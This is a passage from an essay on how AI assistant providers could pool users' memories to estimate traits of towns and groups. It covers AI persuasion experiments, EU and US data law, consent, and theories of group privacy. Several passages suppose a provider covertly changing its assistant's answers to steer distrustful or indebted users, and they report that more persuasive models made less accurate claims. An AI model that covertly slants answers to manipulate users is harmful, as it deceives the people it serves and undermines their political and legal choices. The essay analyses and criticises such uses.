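| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

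The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Later work also suggests that volume matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. When they limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared.

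Not every study finds that personal data adds so little. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants, in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading people than humans without it. Both the persuader and the access to information differed, so the comparison cannot show how much the information contributed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the wider literature as split, with some tailored messages beating generic ones and other large studies finding little benefit over a strong generic prompt.

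A better objection is that an assistant's memory contains much more than nine facts and an opinion. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested something closer to real memory. In it, 992 people discussed relationships with a model every day for five days, and for some of them the model kept summaries of earlier sessions. Repeated use did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the model seemed, although personalisation affected how people shared information and sought advice. The study did not cover politics, and five days is short compared with years of use. The effect of long-term memory on political persuasion has not been measured.

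It is also uncertain how far any of this applies outside an experiment. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* that a conversation with an AI shifted candidate preferences in the US, Canada and Poland by more than video advertisements typically do. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out. People who don't expect this might be less guarded, or might not stay in a political conversation long enough to be persuaded.

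### Whether knowing the electorate matters anyway

Pooled data can be harmful even when personalisation adds little, because the larger gains in the table came from learning what persuades people in general. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to build the model that chose replies. They had measured how much each participant's opinion moved in those conversations. At every turn, the model picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. This method does not require knowing who the listener is. It added less to the leading commercial models, about 0.6 points on average. A provider has far more conversations, but it usually lacks the before-and-after ratings and would have to look for changes of mind in later chats or memories.

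Knowledge of an electorate can also show where a small shift in votes could change the result. In a September 2026 survey that Hagar cites, 11% of registered US voters reported using chatbots for election information. In a district with 100,000 voters, that would be 11,000 people. If slanted answers switched 1% of them from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 220 votes, which would be enough to decide the election in only a few districts. The 1% is hypothetical, since no experiment has measured how many real votes an assistant could change.

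For party and vote, however, pooled memories probably add little to what a well-funded campaign already has, at least in countries with good polling. Campaigns can see which districts are close from the public results of past elections, and much of the US has public lists of registered voters with their parties. Cerina's poll also did worst at ranking the closest states, where a campaign most needs help.

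The case is stronger for positions and dispositions. No public register records which towns have lost faith in the courts, or which local grievance undecided voters keep bringing up. A campaign could use this information to choose an issue for a whole town and send everyone the same message. It is unclear how much the campaign would gain, partly because AI persuasion seems to work on most kinds of people. In the 2026 experiments, AI significantly outperformed humans in 45 of the 49 groups examined. If nearly everyone can be persuaded, a good argument would help a campaign more than knowing who is persuadable.

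Unlike a political campaign, a provider already talks to voters individually and in private through its assistant. A campaign that learns where distrust is highest still has to buy advertising or knock on doors, and its opponents can see what it is doing and respond.

### Rules on political data and advertising

EU law is the most specific on this subject. The GDPR bars companies from processing data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends to data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. A provider that guessed a European user's party from notes about church and work would therefore probably need an exception too.

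The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It lets advertisers use personal data to target people online only if the data came from those people and they explicitly and separately consented to its use for political advertising. It bans profiling based on specially protected data, including political opinions, even with consent. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU.

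Both laws fit the targeting of individuals better than the targeting of places. Labelling each user's politics to build a table would fall under data protection law, but it is less clear whether the finished table would. A campaign that used the table to put up the same posters across a town would not be targeting anyone with personal data. It is also unclear whether the advertising rules would cover a provider that changed its assistant's answers on its own initiative and without payment.

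Providers have their own rules. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Anthropic relaxed its ban on political content in September 2025 but continued to prohibit deceiving voters and targeting them for campaigns. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to keep ads away from political topics and conversations private from advertisers.

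The usage policies restrict what customers do with the models, but they do not stop a provider from analysing its own users' politics or acting on the results. Anthropic does limit what it stores itself by leaving politics out of Claude's memory by default, but the notes can still include a user's job, town and hobbies.

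## Why individual consent does not cover facts about groups

The EU's exception for explicit consent reflects an idea behind much of privacy law, that people decide about their own data. This works reasonably well for one person's file. It works badly for a table of how common debt or distrust is in each town, even if every user reads and understands the consent form. The argument runs as follows:

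1. A user who consents authorises the use of data about herself.
2. An estimate about a large group hardly depends on any one person's data.
3. The estimate also describes people who refused to take part and people whom nobody asked.
4. So no user's consent can authorise the estimate on behalf of those other people, and no user's refusal can prevent it.

If the estimate needs a justification, the provider has to find one other than its users' consent. This does not mean that making the estimate is wrong, or that the provider needs anyone's permission.

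### What happens when people opt out

Suppose a provider has 100,000 users in a region and 42% of them are in debt. If one indebted user leaves, the share falls to 41.9994%, a change nobody could notice.

Suppose half of the users opt out at random. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance. If the users are a random sample of the region's residents, it is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share in debt and n is the number of users. With all 100,000 users, that is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 100,000), or about 0.16 percentage points. With 50,000 it is about 0.22 points, so losing half of the users makes the estimate only slightly less precise.

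| Share opting out at random | Users left | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1.56 |

Even if 99% of users refused, the provider would still have data on as many people as a typical national poll. Refusals matter more in small places. In a town with 200 users, the standard error would rise from 3.5 to 4.9 percentage points if half of them refused.

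In practice, people who opt out probably differ from those who stay. Suppose 60% of the users in debt opt out, but only about 43% of the others do. Half of the users still leave, but only 16,800 of the remaining 50,000 are in debt, so the provider's estimate is 33.6%. That estimate is too low by 8.4 points, which is about 40 times the standard error.

Refusals can therefore spoil an estimate, but the people who refuse have very little control over the result. They don't choose the size or direction of the error, and the provider can still publish the figure. If the regional government used that figure to decide how much debt advice to fund, it would fund too little, partly because people in debt had refused in order to protect themselves.

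The provider can also correct much of the error that opt-outs cause. If opting out is related to age, post-stratification by age will correct part of it. Surveying a few hundred of the people who opted out could correct most of it. The survey would show that about 50.4% of them are in debt, and averaging that with the 33.6% among people who stayed gives 42%.

Refusal prevents an estimate only if nearly everyone refuses, or at least nearly everyone with the trait. A default can achieve this, though separate choices usually can't. Presumably few Claude users change the default that keeps religion and politics out of its memory. If a random 1% did, the table's last row would apply to the provider. In practice, the users who changed it would not be a random sample, so the provider's estimate would probably be worse than the one in that row.

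### Deciding for other people

*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) describes a "tyranny of the minority", in which the few people who disclose something determine what a company can infer about everyone who resembles them. Its example is the American retailer Target, which knew that customers who had joined its baby shower registry were probably pregnant. Target's analysts worked out what was distinctive about these women's shopping and searched other customers' records for the same pattern. Target could then list a woman as likely to be pregnant even if she had told it nothing.

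According to Barocas and Nissenbaum, one person's refusal matters less the more representative the consenting people are. Those who consent may not be representative. Women who join a baby registry may shop differently from other pregnant women, and a town's assistant users may differ from its other residents. The company's inferences about the whole group will then be less accurate, but people in the group still have no say over them.

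Target needed a record of each woman's purchases to predict whether she was pregnant, but a lender with a table of debt by town can estimate an applicant's debt from their address alone.

Clearer privacy notices would not solve the problem. Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that companies often think of new uses for data only after they have collected it. Someone who turned on ChatGPT's memory in 2024 so it would remember her diet could not have considered a use that nobody had yet planned. Even if the provider had told her everything, she would still have been deciding only for herself.

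Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argues that this is part of how data companies make money. In her account, a person has a vertical relation with the company that collects their data and a horizontal relation with everyone who shares some relevant feature with them. Privacy law deals almost entirely with the vertical relation.

Viljoen illustrates this with an invented company, TattooView AI, that sells software to the police for recognising gang tattoos. In one version, the company uses photographs of prisoners, including Adam, who had no real choice. The police later detain Ben, a stranger to Adam who has the same tattoo. A right to refuse would probably have protected both men, because Adam would have used it.

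In the other version, Adam regrets his past as a gang member. He posts pictures of his tattoos on a website for enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. His consent is genuine and the police use the pictures as he wished, but Ben is no better off. Similarly, a user might gladly let a provider count her debt, hoping the figures will bring a debt adviser to her town. A lender could use the same figures to charge her neighbour more.

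Viljoen thinks it is misleading to compare the effect on Ben to pollution, as economists might by calling it an externality. A factory owner would get rid of the smoke if it were free to do so, but a data company would not give up its ability to learn about some people from others, because much of the data's value lies there. Paying users for their data would not help Ben either. LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, a shorter statement of her argument, says that even if someone consents under ideal conditions and earns a wage for her data, the company can still use it to profile other people in the same groups.

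People who share their data may also risk much less than the people it affects. Viljoen cites US immigration agencies that bought phone location data from the company Venntel and used it to find people they suspected of being in the country illegally. The data came from apps on millions of phones, including games and weather services. A citizen who shared her location with a weather app faced almost no risk of arrest, so she had little reason to refuse.

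Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive privacy*, argues that a user who consents decides on behalf of many other people. He proposes a new kind of protection called predictive privacy. Someone violates it by predicting personal information about an individual or group without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment.

Under this definition, the prediction does not have to be correct. Mühlhoff's reason is what he calls the prediction gap, the difference between a statement about a population and a bet on a single case. A lender ignores this gap if it assumes that an applicant has money trouble because 70% of users in her district do. If the figure also holds for applicants from the district, the lender will be wrong about 30% of them, and those people may have the strongest grounds for complaint.

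The definition is very broad. Taken literally, it seems to cover a health service that estimates diabetes rates by district without telling residents, then opens clinics in only some districts. Mühlhoff accepts that prediction has beneficial uses. Under his second definition, predictive privacy protects the community against the power that prediction gives large data processors. This definition fits a provider with hundreds of millions of users better than a local health service, but he does not specify how much of this power is too much.

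Some people are in the data without having chosen to be. Garimella found that more than one in four users with memories had entries that identified someone else. Suppose a user's memories include a note that her brother in another town has lost his job. A provider that counted unemployment could include him. If he has his own account, opting out there does not remove the note from hers. Data protection law gives him rights over the note because it is about him, but he can use them only if he knows it exists.

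### Learning a fact and acting on it

Learning a general fact about a group seems to wrong nobody in most cases. If a poll finds that 42% of a region's residents are in debt, the residents who declined to answer have no obvious complaint, and pollsters don't ask permission from people they never interview. This is consistent with the consent argument, which is only that the respondents' consent doesn't make the poll acceptable to everyone else. The poll may be acceptable because the fact is harmless, because the public can see the results, or because nobody uses them against the people they describe.

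People usually complain about what someone does with the fact. A council and a lender might read the same table of debt by town. The council opens an advice office in the most indebted town, while the lender raises interest rates for every applicant who lives there, including those who owe nothing. Even if the objection excuses learning which town has the most debt, it does not excuse raising those rates.

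Rules that apply only to actions have two weaknesses. Whoever publishes a table cannot control its later uses, and a provider can act on an unpublished table without anyone noticing. If a provider changed what its assistant told people in a distrustful town, the residents would not know there was a decision to contest. For similar reasons, Mühlhoff wants rules to apply when a company develops the ability to predict, before it uses that ability on anyone. Such rules would also delay or prevent some estimates that would have hurt no one. The choice between the two kinds of rules depends partly on how easily outsiders can detect misuse, and with a private assistant they probably can't detect much.

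Researchers and public health agencies need facts about groups too. If everyone described by a statistic had to agree to it, a single resident could stop an agency from publishing the asthma rate near a motorway. Even a rule that let people remove only their own data could bias the results, as in the debt example.

Barocas and Nissenbaum reply by comparing data processing with medicine. Before a patient signs a consent form for a clinical trial, an ethics board has already judged that the likely benefits justify the risks. Her consent matters, but it is only one of the safeguards. In commercial data processing, they argue, consent and anonymisation have been the only safeguards, and a company that has either one can do almost anything. They want to keep consent, but have someone judge whether the purpose is legitimate before anyone asks for consent.

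On this view, the value of research is a reason to review a provider's purposes, and some of the provider's estimates might well pass that review. A map of loneliness by district could help a health service decide where to send support. Viljoen also warns that a legal system built around individual claims may block both beneficial and harmful uses of data. The disagreement is about who should judge. Viljoen wants democratic institutions to govern data, while Mühlhoff wants affected groups and the wider community to hold rights that now belong to individuals, such as access and deletion. Either arrangement would be slower than a company's own review, and neither exists for assistant memories.

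The argument does not give a veto to anyone who objects, because it denies that one person can decide for others, whether by consenting or by refusing. If 9,000 of a town's 10,000 residents want a table of local debt, the argument does not give the other 1,000 the power to stop it.

A decision about the table is therefore more like a decision about where to build a road, which affects everyone in town and can't be made by one resident alone. Towns make these decisions through votes and councils, usually with some protection for the minority. The comparison works less well for people in debt or people who distrust the courts, because they have no council to agree or refuse for them. Philosophers also disagree about whether such a group can have a claim of its own.

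### How the law treats aggregate data

The GDPR protects personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Recital 26, in the preamble, excludes anonymous information, including when it is used for statistics or research. A table of debt by town is anonymous if its counts are large enough that nobody can identify the people counted. The rights to see, correct or delete data apply only to data about the person making the request, so residents cannot invoke them for their town's figure.

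To make the table, however, the provider must first process each user's memories. It needs a legal basis for this, such as consent or a legitimate interest of its own that the users' interests do not outweigh. For notes on health, religion or politics, it also needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. One exception covers statistical purposes, but it requires a basis in EU or national law, so a provider cannot qualify just by calling its project statistics.

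Users can object to processing that relies on legitimate interest, and the provider must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. But each objection removes only one person's notes, which barely changes a large table. Withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. According to Mühlhoff, under the current interpretation a company can satisfy a deletion request by anonymising the record, and can then use it for later estimates.

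Recital 162 comes close to distinguishing learning from acting. It describes the result of statistical processing as aggregate data and rules out using that result, or the personal data behind it, to support decisions about a particular person, such as setting an applicant's interest rate. However, recitals only guide how the law is interpreted, and it is unclear whether this one would still restrict an anonymous table after a provider sold it to a lender.

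When the lender applies the table to a named applicant, its guess about her is probably personal data. Mühlhoff considers the GDPR weak here too, partly because its article on automated decisions covers only fully automated ones, so a company can avoid it by having a person approve the output. In December 2023, a few months after his article appeared, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole by ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The ruling helps applicants who have been scored, but not the residents of a town where a bank closes its branch because of a table.

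The EU may soon amend the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The package's amendments to the AI Act are in force, but its changes to data protection are still under negotiation. The Commission wanted the definition of personal data to depend on whether the organisation holding the data could identify the person. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities objected that this went further than the case law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept the existing definition in its negotiating position of October 2026.

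The Council kept part of the Commission's idea. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes a new article on pseudonymised data, such as files in which codes replace names. These files would not count as personal data for an outside recipient who could not identify the people in them. A research firm that received coded memories from a provider might therefore be able to tabulate religion by town without the GDPR applying. The provider can identify its users, so it would still need a legal basis for sharing the files, and contractors working on its behalf would also remain bound by the GDPR.

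The Council's text would also allow companies to rely on legitimate interest when they develop and operate AI systems, though people could still object. It would make an exception for sensitive data only when the data is present incidentally, so a provider that deliberately labelled its users' faith or politics could not use that exception.

One of the Council's proposed rules would restrict the use of aggregate figures. According to KIberblick, websites could measure their own audience without consent if the results were anonymous and aggregated, but they could not pass the data to third parties, combine it with data from elsewhere or use it for another purpose. The GDPR sets no comparable limit on what a provider may do with an anonymous table made from assistant memories.

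The Omnibus would also define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time (Wyber, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, 2026). The Council supports a principles-based definition and would exempt research from some obligations (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). A broad definition might let a provider treat a study of its own users as research. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, so the text could still change. None of these proposals would give a say to people whom a table describes but whose data it does not contain.

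The United States has no general federal privacy law, and several states' privacy laws explicitly exempt aggregate data. The California Consumer Privacy Act exempts information about a group of consumers if the company has removed individual identities and cannot reasonably link the information to any consumer or household. It also exempts de-identified data if the company takes reasonable precautions and publicly commits not to re-identify it. Utah and Iowa exempt both kinds of data, and Virginia exempts de-identified data.

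California is stricter about inferences about individuals. Mühlhoff notes that the state's definition of personal information includes inferences a company draws to build a profile of a consumer's attitudes, preferences or psychological trends. A Californian could therefore ask a provider whether it has inferred that she distrusts the courts, but she could not use the same right to get its estimate of distrust in her county.

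Providers' privacy policies use these exemptions. OpenAI's policy of June 2025 allows it to aggregate or de-identify personal data and use the result to analyse how people use its services, improve those services and conduct research. OpenAI promises not to re-identify de-identified information unless the law requires it. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 allows it to use aggregated or de-identified data to conduct research, study user behaviour and train models.

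These clauses protect users mainly against identification. They do not limit which towns, faiths or occupations a provider may study, and purposes as broad as research or service improvement rule out very little. The provider's estimates may also describe people who have never opened an account and so have not agreed to any of these terms.

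## Whether a group can have a claim to privacy

If no single user can decide on behalf of everyone an estimate describes, perhaps the group can. Advocates of group privacy hold that a group has an interest in what others learn about it, beyond each member's own privacy. *Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017) collects essays on this idea by lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, who disagree even about what counts as a group.

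### Four kinds of group

Pooled memories could describe very different kinds of groups, including organised bodies such as trade unions, which have a membership list, elected officers and a procedure for making decisions. If a union's organisers use an assistant to draft leaflets and book halls, the assistant's memories of that work, taken together, could reveal when the union plans to strike.

Muslims in a city see themselves as a community and may have several associations, but no single body speaks for all of them. The residents of a town have less in common. They have a council, but its powers rarely cover what a company infers about them.

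An ad hoc group exists only because an analysis puts it together. One example would be the users whose memories suggest both financial distress and distrust of the courts. Most of these people have never met, and many might reject the description. A provider with 20 yes-or-no labels for each user could define such groups using 3²⁰ different profiles, or about 3.5 billion, because a profile can require, exclude or ignore each label.

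Groups can also change from one kind to another. If the users in financial distress learned that a lender was buying figures about them and formed an association to stop it, they would become an organised body.

### Shared secrets and outside inferences

The ethicists Michele Loi and Markus Christen distinguish two meanings of "group privacy". In the first, which they call "what happens in Vegas stays in Vegas" privacy, members share information with one another and keep it from outsiders, as the union does with its strike date. Often the secret needs to be kept only from particular people. An American football team can plan its next play in front of a television audience, as long as the other team doesn't find out in time. A provider that learns the strike date may do the union little harm until it passes the information to the employer, perhaps as a strike-risk score.

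Loi and Christen find it plausible that some groups have a right to this kind of privacy as groups. A secret that four friends share is not private to any one of them, so the group's privacy is more than the sum of its members' individual privacy. A union or a football club also has interests that outlast its current members, and it can appoint someone to defend those interests.

The other meaning is inferential privacy, which a person loses when outsiders can validly infer more about their sensitive characteristics from the data available to those outsiders. A table of debt by town reduces the inferential privacy of each town's residents, although no resident has betrayed a confidence and the residents may not have known their town's figure themselves.

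Loi and Christen consider an absolute right to inferential privacy implausible, both for individuals and for groups. For the sake of argument, they grant a limited right to as much protection from inference as is possible without unreasonable burdens or limits on other people. They argue that even this limited right would belong at most to the individuals in an ad hoc group, not to the group itself. They take no position on whether a group whose members recognize themselves as a group, like a union or a religious community, could hold the right collectively.

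Their case against an absolute right rests partly on medical research. If smokers had held such a right, they could have blocked the discovery that smoking raises the risk of cancer, which future smokers needed to know. People also can't help drawing some inferences, such as realising from hints that a friend has lost her job, so they can't have a duty not to draw them.

One argument against a group right to privacy draws on the two main theories of what rights are for. If rights protect interests, an ad hoc group has no interests to protect beyond those of its individual members. If rights give their holder control over other people's duties, an ad hoc group can't exercise that control because its members don't know they form a group. Once they find out and organise, they are no longer an ad hoc group, and this objection no longer applies.

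### Whether an analysis can create a holder of rights

Floridi argues that data analysis mostly targets types of people rather than named persons. A lender, for example, may care only whether Alice belongs to a group that tends to repay, not who she is. He therefore thinks a law that protects only identifiable individuals misses much of what companies do.

Sceptics reply that groups are too fluid to have rights. The passengers on a bus, for example, are a different group after every stop. Floridi answers that nobody has to work out which groups exist before asking whether someone has wronged one. An analyst starts with a purpose and creates the group by choosing the features that matter for it. If a provider defines a set of "distressed and distrustful" users, that definition determines who belongs. This answers the worry about identifying groups, but a provider could also define the set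 of users whose names have seven letters, and that set has no obvious rights.

Floridi uses a pile of books to explain two ways a group could have a right to privacy. On the moderate view, the group has the right only because its members do, just as the pile is flammable because each book is. On the strong view, the right belongs to the group alone, just as the pile can be too heavy to lift even though every book is light. His example is a private funeral, where the mourners have a right to keep others out as a group, not as separate individuals.

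The comparison with weight works for facts, since a town can have a debt rate of 42% although no single resident does. It works less well for rights, because a group can have a rate without having an interest in keeping it private. The funeral example doesn't settle whether the distressed users have a group claim to privacy either, because the mourners chose to gather, whereas the provider grouped the users without telling them. Loi and Christen accept the funeral example but do not extend it to ad hoc groups.

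Floridi's moderate view is easier to defend. He argues that sometimes the only way to protect a person is to protect the group she belongs to. He compares most people to sardines, which may each think the net is meant for them when the fishermen want the whole shoal. One can accept his view without believing that the group has any rights of its own.

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt makes the fullest case that ad hoc groups can have a claim to privacy. He starts from the fact that the members of such a group share the features that define it. If several people who fit a profile default on their loans, a lender may raise its risk estimate for everyone else who fits it. Each member therefore has a stake in the profile, though none of them controls it.

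Mittelstadt proposes that an ad hoc group has a right to "inviolate personality", a phrase from Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis's 1890 article on privacy. Following Floridi, he takes this to mean protection against unknown, undesired or unintentional changes to one's identity. An ad hoc group's identity consists of the rule that selects its members and the predictions attached to them. A provider that creates the label "distressed and distrustful" without the group's agreement would breach this right, even if the label is accurate and the provider never uses it.

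Mittelstadt accepts that an ad hoc group cannot act, but he thinks it can still hold rights because others can wrong it. An infant, for example, has rights that only other people can enforce. He calls this conclusion tentative, and suggests that if ad hoc groups cannot hold rights, the same protections could rest on individuals' rights or the companies' duties.

The comparison with infants seems to be the weak point. An infant can suffer, but it is hard to name anything that would be bad for the group of distressed users without being bad for some of the users. When a people disappears, its language and customs can disappear too, but if everyone in the distressed group paid off their debts, the group would disappear without anyone losing anything.

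Mittelstadt describes a strong version of the right, in which its holders could control the analysis, and a weak one, in which companies would have only a non-binding duty to inform people. He considers a version between the two feasible, which would give holders oversight but not control. He would also weigh the right against individual privacy and the benefits of the analysis, so it would not work as a veto.

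### What groups stand to lose

Taylor starts from what can happen to groups, mostly in poorer countries, where legal protection is often weak. She cites a count that found data protection laws in only 8 of 55 countries in sub-Saharan Africa in 2013. In one of her cases, a Harvard project analysed satellite images of Sudan in 2011 to document alleged massacres. The best images then available to civilians could not reliably show individuals, but the project's director, Nathaniel Raymond, saw signs that people there were acting on the published analysis, "for good or for bad". Someone also appeared to be hacking the researchers' communications and targeting their local contacts.

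Taylor's discussion of Ebola suggests that less detailed data can even be worse for a group. During the epidemic of 2014 and 2015, authorities in West Africa fenced off a slum and guarded its gates, confining healthy people with sick ones. Most phones in Liberia revealed only their nearest mast. Taylor argues that such data might have encouraged more quarantines of whole areas, while the finer data available in London or New York could in theory have let officials trace individuals. Removing detail is a standard way to protect individuals, but here a lack of detail could have exposed everyone in an area to quarantine.

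Taylor concludes that groups need protection as entities. She presents her main cases as potential harms, and Raymond described the evidence from Sudan as circumstantial and anecdotal. The cases show fairly convincingly that hiding names is not enough to keep people safe. They are weaker evidence that the group itself has a right, because it is individuals who would be attacked or confined.

Mantelero, a lawyer who contributed to the same volume, compares data protection to environmental protection. A town has an interest in clean air even if some residents don't mind the smoke. Similarly, he argues, people in a neighbourhood have a collective interest in not being stigmatised as likely defaulters, even if some are happy for a credit-scoring company to use their data. This interest concerns how companies use information more than whether it stays secret. Protecting it would therefore mean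 prohibiting a discriminatory credit score, but not necessarily a survey of debt.

In some countries, unions negotiate with employers over surveillance at work, because individual employees have too little power and often don't understand what the employer is doing. But an ad hoc group cannot elect representatives, so Mantelero would give the leading role in protecting it to data protection authorities, the public bodies that enforce privacy law. They would oversee a risk assessment before a company used its analysis, and associations representing the affected interests would take part.

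Loi and Christen reject this as an account of ad hoc groups, in which they see only individual interests and no collective interest for an authority to represent. The practical difference may be small, though, because an authority that stopped a lender from penalising a neighbourhood would do the same thing whether it was protecting the neighbourhood or 10,000 individuals.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a provider labels 40,000 users as distressed and distrustful without their knowledge, and its assistant begins to steer them away from taking disputes to court. Floridi and Mittelstadt would say the users' ignorance of the label does not weaken the group's claim, and Mantelero's authority could act without a complaint. Taylor treats such ignorance as typical of the groups that need protection. Loi and Christen would say the group has no right of its own here, although its members may.

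If a group's right depended on awareness and nothing else protected the members, a provider could prevent the right from ever arising by keeping its labels secret. Loi and Christen avoid this odd result partly by holding those who produce and use the knowledge responsible for its effects on society. The steering is objectionable on any of these views, but they differ on whether the label itself is. If the provider deleted the label without using it, it is hard to say what the 40,000 users would have lost.

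Members of a group may also disagree about disclosure. The memories of users in a religious community might indicate that domestic violence is common there. The community's leaders might want the figure kept quiet, while some of the women want it published so that the city will fund a refuge. If the community holds the right to privacy and its leaders exercise it, the right protects the abusers. This has happened with family privacy. Van der Sloot notes that the law historically let the father speak for the family, and that feminist writers have criticised family privacy for hiding abuse.

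None of the positions handles this well. Floridi acknowledges the problem with family privacy but doesn't explain who should decide for a divided group. Mantelero argues that a collective interest can exist even when members disagree, but here the women's safety and the community's reputation both look like collective interests. Taylor quotes Raymond's warning that community consent is "gendered, class-based and ethnic", so the people who give it may not be the ones at risk. Mittelstadt worries that restrictions made for a group could reflect the views of one particularly motivated member. Loi and Christen's limited individual right gives each woman a claim that her leaders cannot waive, but it would give the same claim to a woman who wants the figure suppressed.

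A true finding can still stigmatise a group, as when it shows that gambling problems are three times as common in one neighbourhood as in the rest of the city. Mittelstadt would not accept accuracy as a defence, because the right he proposes concerns who shapes the group's identity. Mantelero and Taylor would look at what the finding exposes residents to, such as higher insurance prices or heavier policing. In Loi and Christen's smoking example, the discovery also exposed smokers to higher insurance prices, but it would have been wrong to let them block it.

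The smoking example seems decisive against a veto, but it does not fully fit a table that a provider keeps private. Researchers published the link between smoking and cancer, so any smoker could use it to decide whether to quit. If a provider keeps its figures on a neighbourhood's gambling to itself, or sells them to a casino, the residents bear the stigma without learning what the figures show. The public value of knowledge is therefore a weak argument for a company that doesn't intend to publish its findings.

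Findings can also help a group get services. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, researchers used mobile phone records to locate people who had fled the capital, so that health workers could direct cholera prevention to them. These people were a group only because they had left the same place, so nobody could have asked the group for permission before finding it.

On a literal reading, the researchers breached Mittelstadt's right when they created this group, but he allows other interests to outweigh it and warns that blanket bans could block beneficial work. Mantelero would not object, since nobody used the records to discriminate. Loi and Christen's limited right would probably permit the work too, because forbidding it would have imposed an unreasonable burden. Taylor also uses Haiti as an example of data that protected people, but she adds that an enemy could use the same method to find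 a group and attack it. Governments have used accurate census tables this way in wartime. It therefore matters who can obtain the data afterwards, even if the original purpose was good.

### Who could bring a claim

Van der Sloot examined who can enforce the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention expressly lets groups of individuals bring complaints, but the European Court of Human Rights has usually required each applicant to show personal harm.

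In one of his examples, from 1996, the European Commission of Human Rights, which then filtered cases for the Court, rejected a complaint from members of Bulgaria's Macedonian minority. They objected, among other things, that the 1992 census form did not mention Macedonian origin. The Commission found that none of them had shown direct practical consequences for their own private life. Residents who objected to an anonymous table of debt in their town would have similar difficulty showing such consequences.

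The Court has been more flexible about pollution, where individual harm is also hard to prove. It has accepted complaints from hundreds of residents at once because pollution reduced their quality of life. In a 1998 case about a factory near the Italian town of Manfredonia, it held that the state should have given residents the information they needed to assess the risks. In later cases it required states to let people take part in decisions about projects likely to affect their surroundings. Similar rights could let residents learn what a provider had estimated about their town and have a say in how those estimates are used, without each having to prove a loss.

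The Court went further in April 2024, when it allowed an association of older Swiss women to bring a complaint about climate change but rejected the complaints of four individual members. It based this decision on the special features of climate change, so the ruling may not help groups that object to data analysis. The GDPR also lets non-profit organisations bring complaints on behalf of people who authorise them, and lets EU countries allow such organisations to act without authorisation. But neither GDPR route can be used to challenge a table of anonymous data, because the GDPR does not cover anonymous data.

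### Groups that keep changing

A provider could recalculate its group of distressed users every night, so a user might belong on Monday and not on Tuesday. Van der Sloot lists this instability among the most serious problems with a group right, together with the lack of a single group interest and of anyone to represent it. He also finds that the usual legal models fit badly. Minority rights protect people who mostly want to belong to their group, such as speakers of a minority language, whereas people in a profile may object to being in it at all. He finds the closest comparison in "wrongful life" claims, in which children argue that they should never have been born, since a group that objected to its own profile would be objecting to its own existence.

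One reply is that courts already deal with groups not defined in advance. Floridi gives the example of a US class action over Electrolux clothes dryers that could catch fire. Anyone who had bought certain models between 2002 and 2011 could be eligible for compensation, and the lawsuit determined who belonged to the group. Mittelstadt treats class actions as one model for protecting ad hoc groups after the fact.

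The dryer owners could identify themselves by looking at the machine in their laundry room, but an assistant user cannot check whether a model labelled her as distressed last March. To tell her, the provider would have to keep a dated record of everyone it had labelled, and that record would itself be sensitive. A rule against certain uses of such labels would avoid this problem, because an inspector could enforce it without finding every member of the group.

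Van der Sloot's further doubt is that a profile often does no harm until someone acts on it. Governments need to know about different social groups to make policy, and a profile based on religion can help the police protect Jewish communities from attack. In the end he judges the objections to group privacy "not decisive" and the remaining problems practical, but he suggests that the matter may belong more to ethics and politics than to law.

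### Whether discrimination law is enough

A sceptic could accept all the harms described so far and say that discrimination law already covers them. If a bank refuses loans in a mostly Black neighbourhood, the residents don't need a new theory of privacy to object. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, US law can also prohibit some practices that harm a protected group, such as a racial or religious one, much more than others, even if nobody intended it. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but European law has a similar rule against indirect discrimination.

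Mittelstadt replies that analysis can create groups that match no protected characteristic. Financial distress and distrust of the courts, for example, are not normally protected. A company may therefore be free to treat people in financial distress worse, unless that group overlaps strongly with a protected one, such as an ethnic minority. Van der Sloot adds that discrimination law works best for a person who can show that someone treated her badly. It deals less well with a general policy based on profiles, such as redesigning a whole district to influence how people behave.

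These gaps could justify adding to the list of protected characteristics instead of creating a privacy right. But discrimination law would still cover only how someone treats people, not what they know. That limit is a defect only if merely learning something about a group can wrong it. The case that it can is good when the group was keeping a secret, and much weaker when an outsider worked out something the group itself did not know.

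### Indigenous peoples and the CARE principles

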